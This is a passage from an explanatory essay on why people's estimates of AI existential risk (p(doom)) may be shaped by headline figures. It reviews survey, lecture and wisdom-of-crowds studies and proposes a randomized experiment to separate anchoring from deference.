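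The same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This affects deference, because a person can only adjust towards what she believes others think. Suppose a forecaster's independent impression is 30 percent, and she believes her peers say 10 percent when they actually say 1. If she averages the two figures in log-odds with equal weight, she will settle on 18 percent, whereas using her peers' actual figure would give 6. She may have overestimated their figure because most of the people she talks to are worried, because she assumes that others think as she does, or because the published figures she has seen tend to be high.

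The following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to find out why the two sides disagreed, using a smaller experiment. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 20 points above the sceptics, and the groups did not move substantially closer. The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

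In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample, 5 percent. That would be a strange coincidence if the figure came from careful reasoning that only some respondents had done. Those who had thought little about it could have repeated a figure from the news, or chosen 5 because it is a convenient round number for something unlikely.

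Large changes in people's estimates seem to be evidence against anchoring, because an anchor should limit how far they move. Carlsmith, for example, doubled his published estimate of 5 percent within about a year, and the economist on Doom Debates raised his own estimate after reading other people's forecasts. These cases show that a familiar number doesn't always strongly influence later estimates, but they are not a fair sample, because people whose estimates stay the same have no change to report.

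### Newcomers at a Harvard lecture

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people's estimates changed after they heard the case for AI extinction risk in person. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment if companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

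| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People with little previous exposure changed their answers most, while only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs.

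This pattern fits anchoring, but it fits the other explanations just as well. A newcomer might have raised her estimate because an argument was new to her, because she trusted Soares, because she wanted to give the expected answer, or because she had a high number in mind. Soares's own estimate was over 77 percent in his review of Carlsmith's report. The study had no groups that would separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker, and no group that answered twice without hearing either.

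Kestin and Soares asked about previous exposure only after the event. Someone who had just heard several unfamiliar arguments might have concluded that she had known less than she thought, and so described herself as a newcomer. This could make the link between inexperience and persuasion look stronger than it was.

The answer options may also have influenced how high the estimates were. Respondents chose from seven ranges. The middle one, 40 to 60 percent, was labeled "roughly a coin flip" and contained the median answer before the event. The lowest covered everything under 5 percent and was labeled "very unlikely or impossible". People who attend a lecture with such a title are probably more worried than most, so we can't tell how much the options added. But the same options appeared both times, so they can't by themselves explain why estimates rose.

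Field's survey tested written arguments by randomly assigning each participant one of four passages to read. The passages were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a journalist at WIRED. The WIRED article served as a baseline because it was about AI but didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after people read the passages, but Field did not find a significant effect from them.

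Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between passages. Field measured agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and someone's p(doom) could rise from 5 to 8 percent without changing their answer. The experts also already had opinions about AI, unlike many of the newcomers at Harvard. The two results are therefore compatible. Neither study tested anchoring, which would require varying the number while keeping the argument the same.

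### What happens when people see each other's guesses

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of seeing other people's estimates, because the researchers control which estimates each participant sees and know the right answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, divided into 12 sessions of 12. The students estimated each of six quantities five times in a row, including the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006.

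Students answered two of the questions without seeing anyone else's answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two, they saw every individual estimate. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money for accurate answers, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

When students could see other people's estimates, their answers converged, but the group as a whole became hardly any more accurate. This can happen if, for example, three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, then learn each other's guesses and each move two thirds of the way towards the average. Their guesses end up closer together, but the average stays the same and is no closer to 100.

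| | Guesses | Average | Typical individual error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 90, 120 | 90 | 26 |
| After | 80, 90, 100 | 90 | 13 |

The typical individual error halves, so moving towards the others was sensible for these people as a group. But the average is still 90, so anyone who consults all three learns no more from it than before. The new guesses look more trustworthy because they are closer together, but they make the truth harder to find, because it was well inside the range of guesses and is now at the very top. Lorenz and colleagues found this narrowing in their groups too, and the students' confidence rose more than any gain in accuracy justified.

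Published p(doom) estimates may have the same problem. If everyone adjusts their estimate to account for everyone else's, as Hinton did for his public figure, each estimate may become more accurate while the estimates as a group become less informative.

The Zurich experiment also shows that the choice of average matters. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre. The students' median first guess was 130, but their mean was 2,644 because a few guesses were enormous. Students who saw "the average" in such cases saw a number far above what most of the group believed. A news story that gives the mean of a p(doom) survey has a similar effect.

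Other researchers doubt that seeing other people's estimates is usually unhelpful. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising, since earlier work had found that people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others. In those studies, participants typically answered anonymously, saw a summary of the group's answers and then answered again.

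One possible reason for the different results is who sees whose estimates. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a control group without social influence, a decentralized network where everyone had similar influence, or a centralized network where a few people had much more. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones (summarized in Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*).

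Influence can improve a group's average if people who are further from the truth are also more willing to change their estimates. Suppose the person who guessed 60 in the example is unsure and moves to 80, while the one who guessed 120 is more confident and moves only to 115. The average then rises from 90 to 95, closer to the true value of 100. If everyone moves towards one prominent person instead, the average depends heavily on whether that person is right.

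P(doom) figures probably spread more like estimates in a centralized network than in a decentralized one. Millions of people have heard Hinton's range, but hardly anyone knows a typical AI researcher's estimate. But centralization isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralization depends on people's initial estimates. If most of the group starts far from the truth and the central person starts close to it, following that person will help.

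People don't always converge after seeing each other's answers, either. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) examines how 59 people revised their answers to 15 factual questions after learning another person's answer and confidence. In a model based on the results, a group's opinions can either converge or split over repeated interactions. Confident minorities on both sides could be one reason the XPT participants kept disagreeing.

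We can't tell from these experiments how strongly headline figures affect p(doom) estimates. The participants answered factual questions, and Lorenz and colleagues avoided any on which people would have no idea of the answer. Many people may have no idea of the chance of extinction by AI, so they might rely more heavily on other people's numbers when they estimate it.

### How to test a headline figure

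A direct test would randomly assign people to see different numbers and keep everything else the same. An experimenter could use two true figures from the same source. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 1,321 answers to the broad question about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent.

| Group | What participants see before giving their own p(doom) |
|---|---|
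| A | No number |
| B | The survey's median, 5% |
| C | The survey's mean, 16% |
| D | The number 5, drawn at random in front of them |
| E | The number 16, drawn at random in front of them |

As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people in groups D and E would first say whether their estimate was above or below the random number. Any systematic difference between D and E would be due to anchoring. A difference between groups B and C could come from either anchoring or deference. If random numbers moved the average answer by 2 points and the survey's figures moved it by 6, deference would explain about 4 of those 6 points, assuming a meaningful number is no stronger an anchor than a random one.

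The comparison between B and C would be useful even without that assumption. Both groups would receive a summary of the same 1,321 answers, so anyone who knew the full distribution would have no reason to change her estimate based on which summary she saw. A large gap would show that journalists can change their readers' p(doom) by choosing between the mean and the median.

The experiment would need many participants because p(doom) estimates vary so much. If the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the experiment would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 50 percent increase, such as from 4 to 6 percent, would take about 500 per group.

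Additional groups could separate the effect of numbers from that of arguments, which the Harvard study could not do. One group would read an argument for AI risk that mentioned no probability, another would see only a probability, and a third would get both. The experimenter could ask everyone again a month later. If the estimates of people who saw only a number had returned to group A's level, the headline figure would have temporarily changed their answers without a lasting effect on their beliefs.

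The results would be easiest to interpret for people who had never heard a p(doom) figure. AI researchers who had known the famous figures for years might barely change their estimates after seeing one again, even if those figures had originally shaped their estimates.
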